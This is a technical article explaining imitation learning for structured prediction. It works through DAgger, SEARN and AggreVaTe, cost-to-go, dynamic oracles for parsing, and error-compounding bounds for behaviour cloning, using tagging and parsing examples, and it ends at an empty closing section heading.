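# Imitation learning for structured prediction with an imperfect, costly or absent expert

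## Structured prediction as a series of decisions

Structured prediction is supervised machine learning in which outputs have interdependent parts, such as a grammatical tag for every word of a sentence, a parse tree, a translation or a computer program. While an ordinary classifier picks one label from a short list, a structured predictor picks a whole object from a set whose size grows exponentially with the object's length, and a loss function scores the object as a whole. Formally, pairs of an input $x$ and its correct output $y^*$ come from an unknown distribution, and the loss $\ell(y^*, \hat y) \geq 0$ measures how far a predicted output $\hat y$ is from $y^*$. The goal is a predictor with low expected loss on new inputs.

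Sheffield NLP's tutorial slides, *Structured prediction*, divide the methods into joint and incremental ones. A joint model scores complete outputs and searches for the best-scoring one. Fast exact search usually requires that each part interact only with its near neighbours, but even that is not always enough. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) points out that the search is NP-hard for most word-based and phrase-based translation models. An incremental model avoids this search by building the output piece by piece with an ordinary classifier. Each choice can depend on anything already built, but an early mistake then becomes part of the input to every later choice.

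Imitation learning trains incremental models. During training, an expert (a person, a program or another model) names the best next piece of the output, and the model being trained, called the learner, learns to make the same choice. How well this works depends a good deal on what information the expert has and when it can answer.

### "John saw Mary"

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduces the vocabulary with a tagger that labels the sentence "John saw Mary" from left to right. If the only tags are N for noun and V for verb, the correct output is N V N.

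A **state** is the input plus the output built so far. The start state is `_ _ _`, with no tags yet, and `N _ _` is the state after John is tagged `N`. An **action** adds the next piece of the output, here the tag for the next word. After three actions the tagger reaches an **end state**, where the output is complete. The example has eight end states and seven states in which a choice remains: the start, two after John and four after saw.

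Each end state has a **loss**. Tagging usually uses Hamming loss, which counts wrong tags, so N V N has loss 0, N N N has loss 1 and V N V has loss 3. A **policy** is a rule that picks an action in each state. A trained policy chooses using features of the state, such as the current word and the previous tag. Running the policy from the start produces one output, and the policy's loss is the expected loss of that output.

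Parsers fit the same mould with more elaborate states. A dependency parser links each word to its head, the word that governs it. In the system that Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, work with, a state consists of a stack of words already read, a buffer of words still to come, and the links drawn so far. There are four types of action:

- SHIFT moves the next word from the buffer onto the stack.
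- LEFT-ARC makes the next word the head of the word on top of the stack, and removes that top word.
- RIGHT-ARC makes the top word the head of the next word, and puts the next word on the stack.
- REDUCE removes the top word, provided it already has a head.

The parser stops when the buffer is empty. The loss is the number of links in the correct tree that the parser failed to draw.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a fragment of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of possible actions at 32,000 to 128,000 per step, and observes that the model's next-token probabilities already are a policy. Feedback often comes only at the end. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), for example, sets the reward to zero at every step before the last. (Work on language models tends to maximise a reward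 where work on parsing minimises a loss. Only the sign differs.)

### Roll-in, roll-out and cost-to-go

An algorithm can test how good an action is in a given state by trying it. It runs a policy from the start until it reaches the state (the **roll-in**), takes the action, runs a policy to the end of the output (the **roll-out**), and measures the loss. The expected loss after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is the **cost-to-go**, $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$.

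We can compare two roll-out policies from the state `N _ _`, where "saw" is the next word to tag. The first is an expert that always gives the correct tag, and the second is a half-trained learner that has learned only that nouns and verbs alternate.

| Tag for "saw" | Expert finishes the sentence | Alternating learner finishes it |
|---|---|---|
| V | N V N, loss 0 | N V N, loss 0 |
| N | N N N, loss 1 | N N V, loss 2 |

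The wrong tag has a cost-to-go of 1 if an expert finishes the sentence and 2 if the learner does. If a coin toss decides who finishes, the cost-to-go is 1.5. A cost-to-go is therefore defined only for a stated policy. For training, both Daumé and colleagues and Chang and colleagues use the difference between an action's loss and that of the best action. A one-step deviation changes a single decision and leaves the rest of the policy alone, as the table does for "saw".

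Tagging under Hamming loss is unusually insensitive to the quality of the roll-out policy. A policy that tags "Mary" without looking at earlier tags adds the same loss to both rows, so the gap between them stays at 1 however bad the policy is. Chang and colleagues therefore treat bad reference policies as equivalent to the optimal one on this task, and good tagging results are weak evidence that a method works with a poor expert.

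With other losses, an action's effect on the loss depends on later actions. Sheffield NLP gives the example of finding names in "I studied in London with Sebastian Riedel", where the loss counts spurious names plus missed ones. Suppose the learner marks "Sebastian" as the beginning of a person's name. If it then marks "Riedel" as the continuation, the loss is 0. If it marks "Riedel" as not part of a name, the loss is 2, for one spurious name and one missed. If it starts a new name at "Riedel", the loss is 3.

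The roll-in determines which states appear in training. When the expert rolls in, the learner sees `_ _ _`, `N _ _` and `N V _`, three of the seven states in which it might have to choose a tag. If it later tags John as a verb, it reaches `V _ _`, a state it wasn't trained on, and one error can lead to more. *SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) identifies this kind of roll-in with teacher forcing, the standard way to train neural text generators, in which the model always predicts the next token from a correct prefix. Rolling in with the learner does reach `V _ _`, and DAgger, the best-known algorithm of this type, then queries the expert for the next tag.

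The number of roll-outs needed to try every action at every position grows quickly. Testing both tags at each of three positions takes six roll-outs, but testing 32,000 tokens at each position of a 1,000-token answer would take 32 million. When the vocabulary is large, Leblond and colleagues try only a sample of the tokens. Roll-outs are unnecessary if an expert can name the best action.

### Where an expert comes from

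In structured prediction the expert is very often a program that looks at the correct output. Daumé and colleagues define the best action in a state as the one that leads to the lowest loss if every later decision is also the best possible:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\min_{a} \; \min_{\hat y \in R(s,a)} \ell(y^*, \hat y)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the set of complete outputs still reachable after action $a$ in state $s$. Under Hamming loss, the best tag for a word is its correct tag, whatever the learner did before, so the formula reduces to a lookup. For example, in state `V _ _` the best tag for "saw" is still V.

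An expert of this type is available only for the training data, because it needs the correct answer. It also relies on the input determining the output. If two competent annotators could tag the same sentence differently, following the one recorded answer may not be optimal.

Knowing the correct output is different from knowing the best action in every state. The two are easy to confuse in tagging, but parsing makes the difference clear. In an example from Goldberg and Nivre, a parser processing the sentence "He wrote her a letter." makes one mistake by choosing SHIFT when it should have linked "her" to "wrote". That link is lost for good, so the parser can no longer produce the correct tree. The standard training rule of the time, which reads its actions off the correct tree, then loses two more links, those from "wrote" to "letter" and to the full stop, for a final loss of 3.

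A loss of 1 was still possible, but only through an action that looks wrong. The word "her" is on top of the stack, blocking "wrote" underneath it, and REDUCE cannot remove "her" because it has no head. The best action is to attach "her" to "letter", a link that isn't in the correct tree. This adds no loss, because the true link for "her" can no longer be made, and it lets "wrote" get its remaining dependents. Someone copying only from the correct tree would never choose this action. Goldberg and Nivre's remedy is a dynamic oracle, a procedure that computes the best action from any state, including those reached by mistake.

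There may also be more than one best action. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, train a speech recogniser that spells its output letter by letter. They score it by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the text. In one example, the target begins "as he" and the model has written "as e". The next character can equally well be "h", "e" or a space, because each can still lead to a total edit distance of 1.

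The difficulty is worse for translation. The common score, BLEU, counts overlapping runs of words between the output and a reference translation, and Sheffield NLP notes that there is no way to tell how a single word will affect the final score. Leblond and colleagues find that computing the optimal policy for BLEU often takes too much computation, so they use the heuristic of copying the reference translation. If the learner has skipped a word, copying by position repeats the word it has just written. Daumé and colleagues suggest searching from the current state for a low-loss ending and taking the first step on the path found. This gives an expert for almost any loss, though the expert is only approximate if the search is.

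An expert can also recommend the next decision without knowing the correct complete output. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026), a survey of scheduling, routing and similar problems, counts human decision makers, rules of thumb and exact solvers as experts. A human dispatcher, for example, can say which van to send next without having the day's ideal schedule. A language model can likewise supply next-token probabilities for any prefix without having the correct answer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this as useful because, once a student model has made a wrong step in a mathematical solution, the teacher model's own worked solution no longer shows how to continue, whereas querying the teacher again at that point might. The survey also warns that a capable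 teacher can mislead after a faulty beginning.

### Kinds of access

The NeurIPS tutorial *Imitation Learning and its Application to Natural Language Generation* places imitation learning between supervised learning, which needs detailed supervision of every step, and reinforcement learning, which needs only a sparse reward. Real projects fall at many points along this range.

| Access | Known in training | Missing |
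|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert on call | The best action in any state the learner reaches | Nothing on the training inputs |
| Recorded outputs only | The expert's actions in the states the expert visited | Guidance after a mistake |
| Correct output, actions to be computed | The correct output and a loss function | The best action off the correct path, until an algorithm or search finds it |
| Suboptimal reference policy | A usable action in any state | Whether a better action exists, and which one |
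| Costly or noisy expert | Actions for a limited number of states, some of them wrong | Labels for the other states, and a sign of which labels to trust |
| Score for the finished output | The loss of the one output produced | The correct output and the loss of any alternative |
| Check of success | Whether a finished output passes | How close a failure came, and which action caused it |

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) notes that structured-prediction methods usually assume an expert that the learner can query. Much language-model training relies on recorded data instead. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) describes next-token prediction on existing text as imitation from a fixed set of expert data. This makes it a form of behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on recorded states and actions with no further queries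 to the expert.

A file of recorded outputs can also serve as a file of correct outputs if a loss function can compare any other output with the recorded one. Edit distance does this for a transcript. A recorded conversation has no such loss function, since a good reply may share hardly a word with the recorded one.

Expert demonstrations often take a lot of computing time. Gawas and colleagues study experts that are optimisation programs, which can take too long to solve each problem to the optimum to produce much training data. On a task of assigning patients to physicians, they let the solver stop once its answer was provably within 2% of the best. The resulting demonstrations led to solutions comparable in quality to those from near-optimal demonstrations, with roughly half the computation.

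Several rows can apply at once. Chang and colleagues describe a busy website that must choose which items to show on its front page, and their position, size and colour. The existing rule-based system is a reference policy that is available for every visitor but probably far from optimal. Visitors' behaviour gives a score only for the page they saw, which is called bandit feedback. There is no correct page to learn from, and a learner that only imitates the old system does not improve on it.

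A project can also move to a different row of the table without collecting new data. Chang and colleagues report that, before dynamic oracles, the default reference policy for their parser took the right action where it was obvious and an arbitrary legal one elsewhere. Dynamic oracles use the same correct trees to compute an optimal action in any state the parser reaches.

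## Training with an optimal expert on call

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert. The resulting classifier may copy the expert almost perfectly on the expert's recorded paths but still do badly alone, because its mistakes lead it to states outside those paths. DAgger, SEARN and AggreVaTe, the three standard algorithms for an optimal expert, all train on states that the learner reaches through its own decisions.

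### How errors compound

Let $T$ be the number of decisions in an output, let each decision add between 0 and 1 to the loss, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total loss of policy $\pi$. Suppose that a cloned policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate of $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

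$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of decisions at which the learner can make its first mistake. Until then it is on the expert's path, where the error rate $\epsilon$ applies, so it leaves the path with probability at most $T\epsilon$. The other factor comes from the loss after it leaves. The learner may then be in states unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case every remaining decision adds 1 to the loss.

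In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen gave an example in which errors do spread like this. A classifier learns to predict the next symbol of a binary sequence from the correct previous symbol, with error rate $\epsilon$. At test time it has only its own previous prediction to go on, and the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^t}{2}$$

The formula fits a sequence in which each symbol either repeats or reverses the one before, depending on the input. If the classifier misjudges this once, every later symbol is wrong until a second misjudgement cancels the first. Each term of the sum is the probability that the symbol at position $t$ is wrong.

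For $T = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the expected number of mistakes is about 1.86. It would be 0.2 if errors did not spread, and the upper bound is 4. The last symbol is wrong 17% of the time, although the classifier's error rate in training was 1%. For $T = 100$, the expected number of mistakes is about 29, compared with 1 if errors did not spread. For very long sequences it approaches $T/2$, the same as tossing a coin for each symbol.

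Recording more of the expert's paths may not improve the learner. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) had a person drive laps of a track in the racing game Super Tux Kart and trained a linear controller to copy the steering. The controller kept falling off the track, and training it on extra laps brought no improvement. The laps were nearly all alike, so they contained few examples of recovering from a bad position.

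### DAgger, line by line

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any initial learner $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the roll-in policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step this policy follows the expert with probability $\beta_i$ and the current learner otherwise.
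3. Run $\pi_i$ on training inputs and record every state it visits.
4. Query the expert for its action in each of those states, including the ones where the learner chose the action.
5. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to $\mathcal{D}$, and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next learner, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return whichever learner does best on validation data.

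In the earlier example, "John saw Mary", the correct tags are N V N. In the first round the expert usually does all the tagging ($\beta_1 = 1$), which yields the states `_ _ _`, `N _ _` and `N V _` with the labels N, V and N. Suppose the first trained learner tags John as V and saw as N. The second round visits `_ _ _`, `V _ _` and `V N _`, and the expert again labels them N, V and N. The learner's tags stay in place, so the expert's labels do not change the path, but they give the next learner an example of what to do after tagging John wrongly.

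The mixing rate $\beta$ is optional. Early learners make many mistakes that later ones won't, and letting the expert take some of the actions keeps those mistakes from filling the dataset with irrelevant states. But it also makes the visited states less typical of the learner. Over $T$ steps, the expert takes at least one action with probability at most $T\beta_i$, so $\beta_i$ has to fall well below $1/T$ before the learner generates most trajectories alone. The theory requires only that the average of $\beta_i$ over the rounds goes to zero.

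Ross and colleagues compared several schedules on the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. When the expert acted only in the first round, the learner covered 2,980 units on average. Halving $\beta$ every round raised this to 3,030. The small gain may arise because Mario tends to get stuck against obstacles, which fills early rounds with copies of one situation unless the expert sometimes frees him. Multiplying $\beta$ by 0.9 each round was much slower. The expert still made about 14% of the decisions in the twentieth and last round, and the learner was still improving.

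Aggregation matters because each learner determines which states are collected next. A learner trained only on the latest batch can correct its newest mistakes but repeat older ones in the next round. Training on everything collected so far forces each learner to do reasonably well in all the states that earlier learners reached. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the racing track. SMILe, an earlier method that returns a random mixture of policies, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

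### The reduction to no-regret online learning

It isn't obvious that this process settles down, because each new learner changes the distribution of states on which it will be tested. The proof treats training as online learning, where a learner chooses a policy in each round before seeing that round's loss function, and the loss functions may change arbitrarily. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is **no-regret** if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

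DAgger fits this description if the loss in round $i$ is the learner's disagreement with the expert on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Training on all the data so far is then the online algorithm Follow-the-Leader, which picks the policy that would have done best up to now. It is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex in the policy, meaning roughly that the loss curves upwards everywhere.

Write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ in round $i$, $\epsilon_N$ for the average loss of the best single policy over $N$ rounds, and $\gamma_N$ for the regret. If the expert takes no part in the roll-in, then

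$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\leq\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The first step holds because the smallest of several numbers is no larger than their average, and the second is the definition of regret. The left side is a learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, which is what matters at test time. As $\gamma_N$ shrinks, at least one learner in the series does about as well on its own states as the best policy in hindsight does on all the states collected.

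With unlimited data in each round, the excess falls to order $1/T$ after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$. With a few sampled outputs per round, the proof requires on the order of $T^2$ rounds, though Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to reduce this to about $T$. Any other no-regret algorithm could replace Follow-the-Leader. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

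### How much can one mistake cost?

A low error rate on the learner's own states limits the number of mistakes. Turning that into a limit on the final loss requires a price per mistake, and this is the role of $u$. It is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \leq u$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the learner can reach. If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate $\epsilon$ on its own states, then

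$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The proof starts with the expert making all $T$ decisions, then switches them to the learner one at a time, from first to last. After each switched decision, the expert makes the remaining ones as well as it can. A switch adds no loss if the learner agrees with the expert and at most $u$ if it doesn't. The learner disagrees at an average rate of $\epsilon$ per step, so the $T$ switches together add at most $uT\epsilon$ to the expected loss.

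In tagging under Hamming loss $u = 1$, since an expert that takes over after a wrong tag gets all the remaining ones right. With $T = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2 extra mistakes, the figure for errors that do not spread. (Here $\epsilon$ is a rate on the learner's states. It may well be higher than the rate on the expert's states, which are often easier.)

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows how DAgger's extra cost grows as recovery gets harder. In its three small examples, one state has zero cost and every other state costs 1 per step. If the expert can return to the zero-cost state in one step, $u$ is 1 and the extra cost is of order $T\epsilon$. If the return takes $k$ steps, the extra cost is of order $kT\epsilon$. If there is no way back, knowing what the expert would do doesn't help, because the expert can't recover either.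 In that case $u$ grows to about $T$, and $uT\epsilon$ becomes $T^2\epsilon$, the bound for behaviour cloning. With the numbers above, the extra cost rises from 0.2 to 1 when recovery takes five steps, and to 4 when recovery is impossible.

Later work confirmed that recoverability is essential. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm that queries the expert can improve on behaviour cloning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) shows, however, that DAgger's dependence on length falls from $T^2$ to $\mu T$ when a wrong action can increase the total loss by at most $\mu$, which plays the same role as $u$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also finds that DAgger's bound is linear in length when $\mu$ is a small constant, and possibly quadratic otherwise.

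The bounds also depend on the form of the loss. The bound for behaviour cloning is the chance of leaving the expert's path, at most $T\epsilon$, times the largest loss an output can have. That loss can be as large as $T$ if it counts wrong tags, but is at most 1 if it records only whether a program passes its tests. If a single wrong token can make the program certain to fail, $u$ is also 1, and the bounds for behaviour cloning and DAgger have the same form. DAgger's theoretical advantage is greatest when the loss adds up over many decisions and the expert can limit the damage from each one.

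### SEARN hands over gradually

SEARN, the algorithm that Daumé and colleagues introduced two years before DAgger, begins with the expert in full control and replaces it a little at a time. The current policy $h$ starts out as the expert. In each round, $h$ produces an output for every training input. At each state along the way, SEARN tries every possible action, lets $h$ finish the output, and records how much worse the result is than that of the best action. These differences form the training data for a cost-sensitive classifier $h'$, which learns to choose actions with low cost. The new policy is a mixture:

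$$h \leftarrow \beta h' + (1-\beta) h$$

At each decision, a separate random draw determines whether the new classifier or the old mixture acts. Here $\beta$ is the new classifier's share, whereas in DAgger it is the expert's. After $n$ rounds the expert's share is $(1-\beta)^n$. The expert needs the correct output, so it can't be used at test time. Once its share is small, SEARN removes it and rescales the shares of the learned classifiers.

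Small steps keep the measured costs accurate. They describe a one-step deviation from the current policy, so they are right only if the new classifier makes one decision in an output and the old policy makes the rest. If $\beta$ is well below $1/T$, the new classifier seldom acts twice in the same output. Daumé and colleagues prove that one round raises the expected loss by at most

$$T\beta\,\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2T^2c_{\max}$$

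where $\ell$ is the new classifier's average excess cost and $c_{\max}$ is the expected loss of the worst possible output. The first term covers outputs in which the new classifier acts once, and the second covers the rest. Their full guarantee sets $\beta = 1/T^3$ and runs for $2T^3\ln T$ rounds. The final policy's loss then exceeds the expert's by at most $2T\ell_{\text{avg}}\ln T$, where $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the rounds, plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/T$.

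For an output of 20 decisions, this means a $\beta$ of 1/8,000 and about 48,000 rounds, which is impractical. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic. The settings are based on the assumption that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy, but in practice the two usually agree after the first round. The recommended procedure is to choose $\beta$ and the stopping point on held-out data.

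The roll-outs also take a lot of computation, and they are noisy when $h$ is random. A common shortcut is to measure costs as if the expert finished the output, which often requires no roll-out. Daumé and colleagues report that on easy problems the shortcut does about as well as sampling from the current policy, and that it typically beats a single random roll-out. At the time, the shortcut was an unproven heuristic.

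### AggreVaTe learns what actions cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show why this is a problem with the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car goes over, the expert only holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that drives off at once therefore agrees with the expert at almost every step, and a method that counts only agreement may rank it above one that drives carefully but makes small steering errors.

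The same problem has milder consequences in the earlier name-finding example. The two wrong tags for "Riedel" lead to losses of 2 and 3, but both errors count the same in DAgger because its training data contain only the correct action.

AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, replaces the expert's action with the expert's cost-to-go. It picks a random position $t$, lets the current learner make the decisions before $t$, tries some action there, and has the expert finish the output. The final loss gives one training example: a state, an action and its cost. As in DAgger, examples from all rounds go into one dataset. A simple way to train on them is to fit a regression model that predicts the cost of each action, and then to choose the action with the lowest prediction. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, write the loss of round $n$ in one formula:

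$$\ell_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim \pi_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\left[Q^{\pi^*}(s_t,a)\right]$$

AggreVaTe takes its states from the current learner $\pi_n$ and its costs from the expert. With a no-regret algorithm and enough rounds, the extra loss is at most $T\epsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average excess cost-to-go of the best available policy on the collected data. This bound has no separate factor $u$ because it weights each disagreement with the expert by the actual increase in cost-to-go, whereas DAgger's bound assumes the largest possible increase for every disagreement.

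Ross and Bagnell show that SEARN's gradual mixing is itself an online learning algorithm, and that SEARN with the expert-finishes shortcut is a special case of AggreVaTe. This gives the shortcut, previously a heuristic, a guarantee.

| | DAgger | SEARN | AggreVaTe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-in | Learner, with optional help from the expert | Current mixture, at first all expert | Learner, with optional help from the expert |
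| Training target | The expert's action | The cost of every action | The cost of the action tried |
| Roll-out | None | Current mixture, or the expert as a shortcut | Expert |
| Training data | All rounds | Latest round | All rounds |
| Final policy | A single learner | A random mixture of classifiers | A single learner |

AggreVaTe needs more data than DAgger to get its extra information, because one run may give the cost of only a single action, while one run of DAgger gives a label at each of $T$ states. This difference matters much less when a program can calculate the expert's cost-to-go directly, as it often can in structured prediction. When it can't, Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining with AggreVaTe.

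AggreVaTe can also be too optimistic, because it scores each action by how well the expert could do afterwards. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. If the expert can drive the ridge, the short road scores better, so a learner trained on those scores takes it and eventually falls, even if it could have managed the safe road. SEARN's original roll-outs are less exposed to this problem because the learned policy gradually replaces the expert in them. LOLS, a later algorithm for suboptimal reference policies, also uses the learner for some of its roll-outs.

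For neural networks, Sun and colleagues drop the growing dataset and follow the gradient of the loss above, using only outputs from the current learner. Each update makes actions with a high cost-to-go less likely. AggreVaTe's guarantee no longer holds because neural networks violate its convexity assumption. In their robot simulations and parsing experiments, however, the learners matched the expert and sometimes beat a suboptimal one.

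### The handwriting experiment

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on structured prediction, using a handwriting dataset that was then a standard benchmark. The dataset had about 6,600 words, with some 52,000 characters, split into 10 folds. They trained on nine folds and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each fold had been the test set once. A linear classifier predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and the letter it had just predicted.

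| Training method | Characters correct |
|---|---|
| Each character separately | 82% |
| Previous letter as input, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| Previous letter as input, trained with DAgger | 85.5% |

DAgger reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 14.5%, or by about an eighth. This was a slightly larger gain in accuracy than ordinary supervised training had got from using the previous letter as an input. SEARN did about as well as DAgger when each new classifier received 80% or 100% of the mixture, but significantly worse when it received only 10%. This may be partly because, at 10%, the expert would still make up 12% of the mixture after the experiment's 20 rounds.

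The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Conditions were ideal for DAgger because the expert simply looked up the correct letter, so it was right in every state, and $u$ was 1. But errors had little room to spread, since words averaged eight letters and only 26 of the classifier's 154 input features depended on its earlier predictions. Ross and colleagues attribute the success of full replacement in SEARN here to this weak dependence, as the same setting had been unstable on Super Mario Bros.

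### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for DAgger and AggreVaTe require an expert that can respond in any state the learner visits. A program that looks up tags can do this easily, but people find it hard. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that in robotics, constant switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, and human experts struggle to give useful corrections. HG-DAgger, a variant, lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control. Such methods tend to work well in practice, although a long stretch of human control can take the system far from the states the learner would reach alone.

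The expert must also perform well from the states the learner reaches, which is a stronger condition than performing well from the start. The static parsing rule that Goldberg and Nivre criticise meets only the weaker condition. It leads to the correct tree if the parser follows it from the first word, but it can recommend poor actions after a mistake. DAgger would use these recommendations as training labels, and the learner would copy them. On-policy distillation runs a similar risk when it queries a larger language model about a smaller one's faulty text.

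Finally, at least one policy available to the learner must be able to imitate the expert well. DAgger drives the learner's error towards $\epsilon_N$, the error of the best available policy, so the guarantee is weak if $\epsilon_N$ is high. But a learner that can represent the expert's policy exactly may not need DAgger, because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning can then bring $\epsilon$ down to zero with enough data. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent theory in which the apparent gap between behaviour cloning and interactive methods disappears under this condition. Querying the expert seems to help most when the learner can imitate it fairly well but not perfectly.

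In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained learners on simulated walking and running tasks. The learners saw only the last three observations, while the experts they imitated saw the simulator's full state. As the tasks lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly and DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with learners that could represent the expert, had found that length had little effect. Song and colleagues conclude that errors may compound mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert, more than because it has too little data.

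Viano and colleagues propose OVI, an algorithm for learners too small to represent the expert's policy. Like DAgger, OVI queries the expert for actions in the states the learner visits, but it requires only that the learner can represent the expert's cost-to-go, which can be much simpler than the policy. Unlike AggreVaTe, it does not need to observe those costs. In control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed behaviour cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's.

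Like the simulator experts, an oracle in structured prediction has an advantage over the learner because it sees the correct output. Song and colleagues found that the expert best suited to a task was not always the best one to imitate. When the motors had random noise, DAgger got better results from experts trained under even stronger noise, substantially for a simulated humanoid and modestly for a dog. This is probably because such an expert acts more consistently across similar states, so a learner that can't tell two states apart loses less by treating them the same.

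## Training from recorded outputs when nobody can be queried

Sometimes all that remains of an expert is a file of outputs. The annotators of a treebank may have moved on years ago, or a company may have kept a retired model's answers but not the model. The usual choice is then behaviour cloning. Given an input $x$ and a recorded output $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the learner predicts each piece from the input and the recorded pieces before it. Training minimises the log loss, which is high when the learner gives the recorded piece a low probability:

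$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Language models trained mostly on recorded outputs write thousands of coherent words, even though the $T^2\epsilon$ bound suggests they should do badly on long outputs.

### Why recordings can be enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the 2024 paper by Foster, Block and Misra, makes the best theoretical case for recordings. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner's set of possible policies $\Pi$ includes the expert's, and that no output can have a total loss above $L$. After training with log loss on $n$ recorded outputs, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

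$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\leq\; \frac{8L\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $T$ does not appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 99% confidence and a pass-or-fail loss ($L = 1$), the right side is about $153/n$. About 15,300 recordings therefore guarantee that the learner fails at most one percentage point more often than the expert, whether an output takes 10 steps or 10,000.

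In the proof, the log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the complete output, so behaviour cloning is maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over complete outputs. Standard results then bound how often the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an output. Only outputs with a disagreement add extra loss, and each adds at most $L$, however far the error spreads.

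This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which starts from an error rate per decision. For example, 1,000 outputs of 20 decisions each, with a 1% error rate, contain 200 errors. If each error falls in a different output, 20% of the outputs contain an error. If the errors fill ten outputs completely, only 1% do. The quadratic bound has to cover the first case. The older analysis also assumed that the error rate per decision falls only as $1/n$, and then multiplied it by $T$ to get the chance of leaving the expert's path. The new proof bounds that chance directly.

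The effect of length still depends on the loss. If the loss counts wrong tags, then $L = T$ and the bound grows linearly with length, as DAgger's does when mistakes are easy to correct.

The learner should also use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. With a separate classifier for each position, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and DAgger can then have an advantage. Log loss matters because training is never perfect. Counting wrong predictions instead gives a similar guarantee if training reaches zero errors, but unlike the log-loss guarantee, it worsens by a factor of $T$ if training stops slightly short.

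An expert that varies its choices, as human writers do, is harder to copy, and the excess loss in general shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the loss adds up over decisions, the number of recordings needed can grow as $T^2$, and Foster, Block and Misra prove that querying the expert cannot remove this growth in the worst case. They also find that querying a consistent expert has no general advantage when the learner shares parameters across positions, even if every mistake can be corrected with little added loss. These comparisons count complete outputs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled states instead, and proves that querying can then beat behaviour cloning when mistakes can be corrected with little added loss.

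The experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* mostly agree with the theory. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between learner and expert did not grow on a simulated walking task and shrank slightly on an Atari game. The gap grew with length in a text task, where a small GPT-2 model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster, Block and Misra attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights grew with length, but this is only a rough measure of complexity. In all these tests the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

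### What breaks the guarantee

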